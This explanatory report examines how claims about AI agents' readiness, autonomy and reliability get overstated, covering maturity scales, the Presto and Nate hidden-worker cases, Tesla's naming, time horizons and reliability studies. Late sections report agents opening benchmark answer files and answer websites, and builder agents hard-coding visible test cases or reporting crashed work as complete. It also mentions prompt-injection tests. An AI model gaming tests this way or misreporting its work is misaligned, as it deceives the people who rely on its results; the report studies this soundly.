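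Some evidence links higher technology readiness levels (TRLs) to better programme results. Olechowski and colleagues cite federal auditors' figures for 62 US defence programmes. Programmes whose technologies were at TRL 7 or higher when system development started finished almost on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by an average of 32 percent and delays averaged 20 months. The programmes with less mature technologies may also have been more ambitious, so immaturity may not explain the whole difference. Another study they cite found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and how well a programme performed. Both findings can be right, since mature technology may help a programme even if the assessment itself changes little.

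On balance, the defence holds when the people discussing the number can ask for the test reports. It is much weaker when the number appears on its own in an advertisement or a submission to Congress.

### Readiness levels for machine learning

A maturity scale also works as a common language only if people use the same one, and in AI they use different ones. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, review more than half a dozen adaptations of TRLs to AI. One has eleven levels, another has ten, and at least two different scales share the name "AI readiness level".

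The best-known of them is the 0-to-9 scale of machine-learning TRLs that Alexander Lavin and colleagues published in 2022. As Vasquez and colleagues describe it, the scale answers some of the complaints above. Reviewers from several disciplines must approve each step up, and a team can move back down through a "switchback" when a component needs rework. A system takes the level of its least mature essential part. To pass the proof-of-concept stage, a model has to work on noisy, real-world data instead of a clean research dataset. At the top of the scale, the team must keep watching for changes in the data that degrade the model.

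The proof-of-concept stage is level 4 on Lavin's scale but level 5 on the European Commission's adaptation of technology readiness levels, so a buyer who compares two suppliers' "level 5" products may be comparing different achievements.

The European version adds that a narrow AI system can reach the highest levels while a more general form of the same technology is still basic research. An agent that handles refunds for one furniture shop may deserve level 9 for that job. If its supplier calls it a "customer-service agent", the same evidence supports a much lower level, because the claim now covers airlines and banks too.

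### What a written description can show

*RAIL*, from August 2026, combines the European scale, Lavin's and a third into one with nine levels, and has language models assign the level from a written description. One model reads the text and finds the most advanced setting in which the authors tested their work, from toy data up to monitored daily operation. Six others each look for one kind of gap: in the definition of the task, the data's availability, its quality, its legality, the expert knowledge or the algorithm. A model that finds a gap can cap the level at 6 or 4, but it has to quote the passage that admits the gap. Ordinary code then takes the minimum:

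level = min(level of the test setting, the six caps, 7 if the field is regulated and the text mentions no certification)

A last model reviews the result and may lower it, never raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tried this on ten master's and doctoral theses, mostly in robotics and computer vision, and compared it with a single model that assigned a level using a scale's rules.

| Method | Average level | Range |
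|---|---|---|
| Single model, original TRLs | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| Single model, European AI version | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Single model, unified scale | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Panel of models, unified scale (RAIL) | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

No experts rated the theses, so nobody knows which row is right. The researchers reason that student projects are rarely one step from deployment, which makes the European row look inflated. That row places six of the ten theses at level 7, a prototype in real use. One of the six had reconstructed a single object with a real camera, and the model's output described this as limited evidence but still assigned level 7.

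The single model gave a thesis on detecting tomatoes level 5 on the unified scale. The panel lowered it to level 4 because the model responsible for data quality found a sentence admitting that the test data were unbalanced. The rules treat silence as neutral, so the thesis would probably have stayed at 5 if the student had left that sentence out. The method therefore penalises candour, since it cannot detect a gap that the text conceals.

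A level inferred this way shows how ready the work would be if the description were true and complete. It can stop a careless or enthusiastic reader from overstating the work's readiness further, but it can't reveal exaggeration already in the description. Companies writing product pages also have stronger reasons to leave things out than students writing theses.

Human judgement offers only a rough check on such tools. Vasquez and colleagues report that an earlier conversational assistant, which assigned ordinary technology readiness levels (TRLs), matched experts exactly on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on three more, but a one-level difference can determine whether a project gets funds or needs a waiver.

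### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) is an attempt to build the strength of the evidence into the scale itself. All five authors work for Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru, and they designed the maturity model and also ran its first trial.

Most maturity models for agents rate the organisation that uses them. Naik and colleagues found two that rate the agent. The Agent Maturity Compass, an open-source industry tool, weights its scores by evidence but has no published validation. The other is the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, a 2025 prototype from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It gives an agent a level from R0 to R5 for each task it supports, based on its benchmark results. In the furniture shop, the ladder would measure how well the agent handles refunds. AgentStripes instead checks what the developer has built, such as a step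 that holds each refund until a person approves it, so an agent could do well on one and badly on the other.

Naik and colleagues assess a single release of an agent at a time and award it between 0 and 7 "stripes", which makes eight levels. They look at 40 capabilities in 12 areas, including whether every run has a limit, whether the agent reports its failures and whether the published code contains passwords. Each capability gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A separate grade records where the evidence for that rating came from:

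| Grade | Source of the evidence | Credit | Highest level it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | 2 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 | 4 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 6 |
| E5a | Runs in the assessor's own test environment | 1.00 | 6 |
| E5b | Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 |

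The last column applies to a handful of safety behaviours, and the weakest evidence among them sets the ceiling.

Each capability contributes (rating ÷ 3) × credit to a score out of 100, in which severe weaknesses count up to three times as much as minor ones. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe. The formula again does arithmetic on ordinal ratings, with odd results. The shop's supplier earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50 for merely describing an excellent approval step in its manual, which is more than the 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47 it earns for writing an adequate one into the code.

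The model limits the damage with three "gates" that a good score can't override. An agent stays at 0 stripes if nobody can tell what it is for, run it or understand its tools, or if its code exposes passwords. It stays at 1 if any of up to six essential safeguards is less than adequate. To go above 2, it has to demonstrate the safety behaviours in actual runs.

Naik and colleagues accept a demonstration only if testers repeat every scenario at least five times and the agent passes every time. They insist on runs because code can contain an approval step that a setting switches off in production. One test uses at least 20 attacks that the developer hasn't seen, each hiding instructions to the agent in a document or web page. A level applies only to the version that the assessors examined, and run evidence that depends on an underlying model lapses when that model changes. Developers may assess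 themselves, but the report has to label the result as a self-assessment.

### The trial on 30 agents

The trial used 30 public Python agent projects, each with at least 500 stars from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Three copies of an Anthropic language model rated the 40 capabilities by reading a selection of each project's code and documentation, without anyone running the agents. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into levels.

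The rules allow an agent at most 2 stripes without evidence from runs, so this limit does not measure how good the agents are. Seventeen agents got 1 stripe, one got 2, and the other 12 were left undecided, in every case because the judges had not seen the file or passage they needed, although it was in the project. The judges read a median of 11 files per project, from folders containing a median of more than 130.

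The clearest shortfalls were in containing the code that agents write and run (16 projects) and in controlling actions with real effects (15). Some of these shortfalls come from default settings. Six of the seven frameworks for building agents failed the safety gate, three of them only because a safeguard they offer is off by default.

When a new panel of judges rated the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels matched. In a separate comparison of 22 projects, both the panel and the selection of files had changed for most projects. Only 11 levels matched, which is no better than chance, although the individual ratings still agreed well. The levels changed because judges abstain when they can't find an essential safeguard, and one missing rating can leave a gate undecided. All the judges came from one family of models, so the 27 matches may partly reflect shared blind spots.

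Two assessors can apply the same rules in good faith and reach different levels because they saw different files. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone reading a maturity level. A developer that chooses the files can influence the level without making a false statement.

An agent's level depends as much on the scoring rules as on the files. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results. Under the earlier version, the same ratings put 26 agents at 1 stripe and four at 2. Requiring a basic safeguard instead of an adequate one would change 13 of the 30 levels. But when the team varied the weights and credits at random 2,000 times, no run changed more than one agent's final level. The levels therefore depend largely on thresholds the team set by its own judgement, and hardly at all on the questionable arithmetic.

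Nobody has validated those levels. The trial had no human raters, and nothing in it links a level to how an agent behaves in use. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using a level to accept an agent for deployment, certify it or rank it publicly. They propose a study in which people who don't know the levels would measure how often agents fail when their tools break and how often they violate their limits under attack. Until someone does this, they write, any statement that more stripes mean fewer failures "would be unsupported".

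## How do claims about an agent's autonomy get overstated?

Maturity levels have written definitions, but most developers describe their agents with a looser word, "autonomous". The furniture shop's supplier could mean any of four things by it.

A supplier that calls a shop's AI agent "autonomous" might mean that the agent has *permission* to act, for example to pay refunds of up to €200 without asking anyone. The supplier might be referring to the *length of task* the agent can finish, from looking up one order to clearing a week's returns. It might also mean that people rarely *step in*, perhaps in 5 cases out of 100, or that nobody *checks the result* before the money leaves the shop's account.

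An agent can score high on one of these and low on the others. For example, it may work all day without interruption while an accountant still reviews every refund in the evening. A buyer who hears "autonomous" and assumes all four will often be wrong, even if the supplier sincerely meant one of them.

### A scale based on the user's role

Scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. Their definitions imply what a supplier ought to show before claiming each one:

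| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | Evidence a claim would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action | A log in which each action follows a command |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point | Records of who did which part, and of takeovers that worked |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Whole runs, including every question and how much the answers contributed |
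| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for approvals, failures and high-risk steps | Runs with planted risky steps, showing that the agent stopped at each |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch the logs or press an emergency off switch | Unselected runs in which nobody stepped in, and a test of the switch |

Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, at level 2, the coding agent Devin at level 4, and The AI Scientist, which automates research, at level 5. One of their open questions about level 4 is how to keep users from drifting into meaningless approvals. If a shop assistant clicks "approve" 300 times a day without reading, an agent classified as level 4 is in practice close to level 5.

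A high autonomy level does not mean that an agent is capable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, follows Feng and colleagues in separating autonomy from capability, and concludes that a test of autonomy should measure how much the agent involves its user. An incompetent agent can be at level 5 if it has no way to ask for help.

Rival autonomy scales use the same words differently, as do those for machine learning readiness. On an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which the survey reproduces, "consultant" is level 2 and describes an AI that helps only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, "consultant" is level 3 and describes the human, so a supplier advertising a "consultant-level" agent could mean either.

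The scale also counts only the *user's* involvement, a gap that matters more for overstated claims. If the supplier's staff secretly handled every refund, the shop would only have to watch, and the agent would appear to be at level 5. Something close to this happened at some American drive-through restaurants.

### The order-takers behind Presto Voice

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In five filings between October 2022 and May 1, 2023, it told investors that the system eliminated human order-taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found this claim false in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

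In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. The text appeared on the screen of a worker, usually in the Philippines or India, who typed the order into the restaurant's system. Software then read a confirmation back to the customer. The software could not process any order without the worker. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 percent of orders.

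The undisclosed workers also made possible a misleading statistic that made a closely supervised system look unsupervised. Presto told investors in January 2023 that its system consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent. It counted an intervention only when *restaurant staff* stepped in, and left out the workers abroad, who were a large part of why restaurant staff had so little to correct.

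One executive warned colleagues in October 2022 against using the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that the system ran unsupervised. Another objected in January 2023 that Presto was quoting the figure to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its filings late in 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It then reported that restaurant staff did not intervene in 85 percent of orders, on average, at restaurants using its own technology, and that only some locations reached 95 percent. The original claim was therefore about ten points too high even on Presto's narrow definition, although the rate may have changed in the eleven months between the two figures. If "non-intervention" has its ordinary meaning, that no human takes part, the correct figure for the original version was zero. Nearly all of the overstatement came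 from the definition, so an auditor who checked only Presto's arithmetic would have missed most of it.

Presto also reported that its system completed 95 to 99 percent of orders automatically at its largest voice customer, where it ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. While Hi Auto's units were the only ones in use, Hi Auto supplied these figures and Presto did not independently verify them. The Space Development Agency had similarly relied on its contractors' informal assessments.

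The SEC charged Presto under a provision that requires only negligence, so the order doesn't establish that anyone intended to deceive. The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. After considering the company's cooperation and poor finances, the SEC ordered it to commit no further violations and imposed no fine.

### Demonstrations with engineers on standby

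Demonstrations can overstate an agent's autonomy because the supplier chooses what to show. If a supplier films an agent handling 20 refunds and shows only the smoothest, the film is genuine but doesn't show how many of the other 19 needed human help. A live trial reduces this problem by letting the buyer choose the task, but if the supplier runs the system out of sight, a person could still step in without the buyer knowing.

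US authorities allege that Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, exploited that weakness. Nate offered to complete a purchase on any shopping site with one tap, using AI to choose the size and fill in the address and payment details. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed virtually all the orders by hand while Saniger was raising the first round of funding. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations that follow.

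Before one investment fund put in money, Saniger arranged for one of its employees to use the app to buy something from an online retailer, and the purchase appeared to succeed. The SEC alleges that Saniger required engineers to stand by during demonstrations to make sure such purchases succeeded, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. A test like this isn't independent, even if the investor picks the product, because the developer knows who is testing and can change how the system handles their requests.

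The same employee asked how often a human had to get involved. In February 2020, Saniger replied in writing that the success rate was 93 to 97 percent. This figure covered "the automation piece only", excluded failures such as declined cards, and assumed a user base that represented the whole world. He added that the rate was above 99 percent for Nate's target customers. The wording describes a hypothetical population, though a reader could easily take it for a measurement. Saniger also gave no count of orders or of interventions, which the investor had asked about.

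The alleged true automation rate was available inside the company. The SEC says an employee told Saniger in June 2021 that automation was "essentially zero". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he restricted access to a dashboard showing the rate and called the data a trade secret. Nate later built simple bots that completed some orders, but they worked only on websites they had been trained on. The company had raised more than $42 million by the time it closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything.

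Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and the SEC sued him the same week. He pleaded not guilty that December and was granted $250,000 bail on terms that let him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's briefing from June, said both cases were still in their early stages, with a status conference in the criminal case set for November 5, 2026. It calls the matter the first of its kind to head for trial, after a series of settlements that left the limits of liability unclear.

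Staged demonstrations are older than AI agents. Quinn Emanuel cites the truck maker Nikola, whose promotional video appeared to show a prototype driving. According to the SEC, the truck was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle, again without admitting or denying the findings.

### Names and small print

A company can overstate a product's autonomy without hidden staff or a staged test. It can give the product a name that suggests it has no limits, even if the instructions describe those limits accurately.

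From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with those features needed a driver's supervision and could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either then or in December 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and broke state law.

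The car industry already had a standard scale for autonomy. The engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation that specify when a human must watch the road, and regulators use them widely. Tesla still chose names that suggested a higher level than its cars had reached, so agreeing on a scale for AI agents probably won't prevent misleading names either.

The penalty shrank at each stage. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the DMV announced that Tesla had avoided any suspension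 by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

Tesla sued the DMV in 2026 to overturn the decision, arguing that the agency had unfairly and baselessly portrayed the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

Buyers have had less success against Tesla than the regulator has. In a separate suit, California customers say Tesla misled them by stating that cars built since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the statement, and did not decide whether it was false. The case continues, but each buyer may now have to pursue a claim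 alone, and few will do that over the price of a software package.

The hardware claim is also harder to test than a claim about what a car does today. It is about what the car could do with software that did not exist when Tesla first made the claim, so no test drive could have shown whether it was true.

### What agent developers disclose

Investigators with legal powers uncovered the facts about Presto, but ordinary buyers have to rely on what developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how much developers had published about 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in documents, websites and demos available by the end of 2025.

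Nothing was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries on the 30 agents, or 17 percent. Among the 240 entries about safety, 135 were empty, or 56 percent. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because the agent's developer adds tools, permissions and account access that the model's testers may never have tried.

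The researchers also rated the agents' autonomy on the scale by Feng and colleagues. Browser agents were at levels 4 and 5, with little chance for the user to intervene during a task. Agents for businesses were at levels 1 and 2 while a customer was designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, according to the AI Agent Index website. The same product can therefore be at level 1 in a sales meeting, where someone steers every step, and at level 5 when it is deployed a month later. Good results in the meeting are weak evidence of how the agent will perform once deployed.

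These levels describe how the agents are designed to work. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and for products that let customers build agents, they assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up. If a developer described its agent too generously, the agent would have received too high a level. *RAIL* has the same weakness because it infers readiness from a written description. The method also would not have revealed a team of workers like Presto's.

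Missing information doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Some developers may evaluate their agents thoroughly and publish nothing, though buyers can't see those evaluations. The researchers gave each company four weeks to correct its entries, but fewer than a quarter responded, and only four offered substantive comments.

### Task length and METR's time horizon

"Autonomous" can mean several things, but only one of them, the length of task an agent can complete, has a widely quoted number published by an outside organisation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls this number the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

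METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from seconds to many hours. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and records which ones it completes. Success usually becomes rarer as the human time grows, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

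The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent chance of success. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, that length is 15 minutes. With a flatter curve, where *b* is 0.5, it is less than 4 minutes. Two agents with the same 50 percent horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they complete the shorter tasks that a business would hand over. METR's early results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that newer ones have far surpassed, were about an hour at 50 percent and about 15 minutes at 80 percent.

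Advertisers can easily turn this into an overstatement. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work unattended for an hour, because the hour is a person's working time and the agent may take five minutes or all afternoon. At the 50 percent horizon it also fails half the time. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which the shop's angry customers do not. And the horizon covers neither the permissions an agent should have nor how often people step in once it is at work, so a long horizon is no argument for dropping the approval step on refunds. (How often an agent succeeds when it repeats the *same* task is a different measurement again.)

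### A claim that states its conditions

In an invented example of a better specified claim, a company announces that 40 agents, directed by one researcher, spent two weeks on a theorem that mathematicians had proved long ago. The agents wrote out the proof in enough detail for a program to check every step, and the program accepted it.

This claim includes the size of the team, the time, the human role and the check, and each detail limits what a reader can wrongly infer. "One researcher" means that the agents had some human direction and, if the account is accurate, that there was no hidden workforce like Presto's.

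The check is the strongest part because it doesn't depend on trusting the company. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, whoever wrote it. Other mathematicians can run the checker themselves, and they need to read only the short formal statement of the theorem and the list of assumptions to confirm that the agents proved the right theorem.

The checker can't confirm the rest of the claim, though. It would accept the same proof no matter how many people wrote it or how long they took, so the company is the only source for the two weeks and the single researcher. Those details also don't show how often the researcher stepped in, which could range from a few instructions at the start to constant correction.

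Few commercial tasks have a check this good, but a supplier can state the other conditions for almost any task. The furniture shop's supplier might write that version 3 of its agent handled 1,000 consecutive refund requests in March, with permission to pay up to €200, and that shop staff stepped in on 60 of them and the supplier's staff on 140. It might add that an outside accountant examined 200 randomly chosen payments and found nine wrong. This description would attract fewer subscribers than "fully autonomous", but the shop could use it to decide which refunds to leave to the agent.

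## How do claims about an agent's reliability get overstated?

Suppliers usually report an agent's reliability as one figure, the share of tasks it completed in some test. Even if the furniture shop's supplier correctly advertises 90 percent, the shop doesn't know whether the agent fails one customer in ten at random or fails every customer who paid with a gift card. The shop could have its staff handle gift-card refunds, but if the failures were random, it would have to check everything.

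### Once in eight runs, or eight times out of eight

Take a single refund that the agent handles correctly with probability *p*, and assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Over *k* attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its chance of succeeding every time, written pass^k, is p^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@k rounds to 100 percent, but pass^k is only 43 percent. The two measures are easy to confuse in print, and a supplier who quotes pass@k to a buyer expecting pass^k can make a mediocre agent look nearly perfect.

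Pass@k is the right measure when a reliable checker can separate good attempts from bad ones. A proof checker rejects every faulty proof, so a mathematician whose eighth attempt succeeds has lost only time and computing power on the first seven. The shop has no such checker, and when its agent pays the wrong amount, the money has been sent before anyone can try again.

Both formulas describe one task, whereas a test contains many, some harder than others. Here are three invented agents that each complete 90 percent of their attempts:

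| Agent | At least one success in 8 runs | Success in all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every task | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always completes 80% of tasks, and the rest half the time | 99.9% | 80% |
| Always completes 90% of tasks, and never the rest | 90% | 90% |

The figures come from applying the formulas to each task and then averaging. Putting the overall success rate directly into p^k gives 43 percent for all three agents, which is right only for the first. An agent with a 90 percent average may therefore succeed eight times in a row on anywhere from 43 to 90 percent of its tasks, and only repeated runs of the same tasks will show where in that range it falls.

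Published average scores don't show how consistently an agent can repeat a task. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well an agent operates a computer. If that is the agent's average success rate, it may complete anywhere from 8 to 73 percent of the tasks eight times in a row. A manager who reads the score as "this will do my weekly report three weeks out of four" is assuming that the agent's success rate on that report matches its average across the test. The average can't show that, though this doesn't mean the score is inflated.

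### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran the repetitions. The six Princeton researchers looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields judge reliability, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What they measure | A failure at the furniture shop |
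|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether repeated runs reach the same result, by similar steps, at similar cost | The agent grants a refund on Monday and refuses the same one on Tuesday |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | It understands "cracked leg" but not "the leg has split" |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher when it succeeds | It is 95% sure of the refunds it gets wrong |
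| Safety (2) | How often it breaks a rule, and how badly | It refunds €4,000 for a €40 lamp |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, made its tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, changed the format of its data and asked it afterwards how confident it was.

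Their measure of whether results repeat is simple enough to work out by hand. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the researchers want to measure reliability independently of capability.

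Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most agents still performed well when tools broke, but some did noticeably worse when the team rephrased the instruction. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones, and for some models it was worse. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation in the customer-service test was a wrong charge or refund, which is probably the most relevant result for the furniture shop.

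Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with detailed scores, shows how far reliability lags behind accuracy. The least accurate agent completes 16.7 percent of tasks and scores 0.69 out of 1 for reliability, while the most accurate completes 80.0 percent and scores 0.85. Part of the difference between the large gain in accuracy and the small gain in reliability comes from the scales. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, more than an agent that completes 71.1 percent of tasks, presumably because the weaker agent fails most tasks every time. Weak agents therefore start with a fairly high reliability score and have less room to improve. Between the least and most accurate agents, the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by about three quarters for accuracy (from 83 percentage points to 20) and by about half for reliability (from 0.31 to 0.15), so reliability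 still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

Two benchmarks are also too few to support broad conclusions, and 26 customer-service tasks is a very small sample. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, and another scaffold might produce different results. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than these results suggest.

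Since the study's first version, the Princeton team has added four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found the same pattern. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The team also corrected its consistency formula after four readers pointed out a mistake. The preprint had made agents look less consistent than they were, because it gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36.

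### Answers the agent has already seen

While preparing the final version, the Princeton team discovered that agents could access the answers to GAIA. The scaffold was meant to give each agent one entry from a file, but the agent could open the whole file, which also contained the correct answer. The folder names showed which benchmark the agent was taking. In many cases, agents had gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The team removed the answers from the files, hid the benchmark's name and blocked the common sites.

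Leaks like these raise a score without making the agent better at new work. They are relatively easy to fix because they happen during the test, and the agent's log shows which files and pages it opened. The log can't show whether the model saw the answers in training.

Contamination was one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for coding agents. The benchmark gives an agent a problem from a real software project and runs tests on the agent's fix. OpenAI built it in 2024 by asking three experts to review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. By February 2026, OpenAI no longer trusted the results. *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese edition of OpenAI's explanation, describes growing contamination of the benchmark and compares training on the solutions to giving out the questions and answers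 before an exam.

The other reason was faulty grading. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected working fixes. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. All of them had passed the expert review. If those tests rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer who had never seen the solutions would score about 84 percent. The best published result at the time was 80.9 percent.

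Leaked solutions raise a score and tests that reject correct solutions lower it, so the 80.9 percent alone doesn't show whether the model's ability is overstated. The audit doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI examined only problems its model often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions will turn up there, but tests that accept incorrect ones would mostly be among the problems models passed, which OpenAI left out. OpenAI is also one of the developers whose models the benchmark compared, so the audit was a kind of self-assessment, even though its findings went against a benchmark OpenAI had built.

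### Tuning to the visible examples

Even without leaks or bad graders, a developer can inflate a score by adjusting the agent until it passes the test cases. The furniture shop might give its supplier two sample refunds. After a week of adjustments, the agent handles both correctly, and the supplier reports a score of 100 percent.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this problem can be when AI agents build other agents. The researchers gave coding agents a written requirement for a new agent, such as one that translates scientific papers, and two example cases. Each coding agent could submit its work on those examples, get a score and comments, and revise. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases the coding agent had never seen.

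Five models each attempted ten such tasks. In 11 of the 50 runs, the builder finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of these agents had its two example cases written directly into the code.

Some of that drop has a different cause. The researchers deliberately wrote unseen cases for parts of the requirement that the examples left out. In the shop, for instance, the written instructions might mention gift cards even though both sample customers paid by bank card. An agent that fails on gift cards may be unfinished. Whatever the cause, its score on the examples greatly overstates how well it meets the requirement.

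A separate set of five tasks in the same study provides better evidence of tuning alone. In these tasks, the builders had to improve a working agent, and the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. On average, the improved versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. One builder wrote rules that recognised keywords from the visible tasks and supplied ready-made instructions for them. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

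The overstatement comes from reporting the practice score as the result, not from the examples themselves. In a follow-up on two of the tasks, builders with two examples scored about 30 points higher on unseen cases than builders with none. Two further examples added nothing on one task and lowered the score on the other.

Such an agent is hard to spot by reading its code. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade the source code of all 50 agents. Excluding the weakest builder's agents, those that scored zero on the unseen cases averaged 44.2 for their code, and the others averaged 45.8. Yet when the researchers ran the new agents, 58 percent of the executions they traced failed outright, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time. Some builders had still reported the work complete. AgentStripes, the maturity model described earlier, caps the level of any agent whose safety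 evidence comes only from code or documents, and these results support that rule.

AgentSWE is a hard benchmark, but it has weaknesses. It has few tasks, which a language model drafted and the researchers reviewed, and language models graded most of the results. I'd still trust the gap between visible and unseen scores more than the scores themselves, since a generally harsh or lenient grader would affect both sets of scores.

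### Publishing the best run

Results also vary from one attempt to the next, so a developer can choose which one to report. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol build the same tutoring feature three times under identical conditions, and the three versions scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A company that sells the third version can fairly quote 90.5, provided the version scores similarly on further cases. But if the company sells the agent that builds the feature, it should quote something nearer the average of 52.2, because its customers will get a new attempt each time.

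The choice of scaffold matters as much. On the paper-translation task, GPT-5.5 scored 0, 21.8 and 42.8 in three scaffolds. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of that spread may be chance. Even so, a developer could publish 42.8 as the model's score without naming the scaffold.

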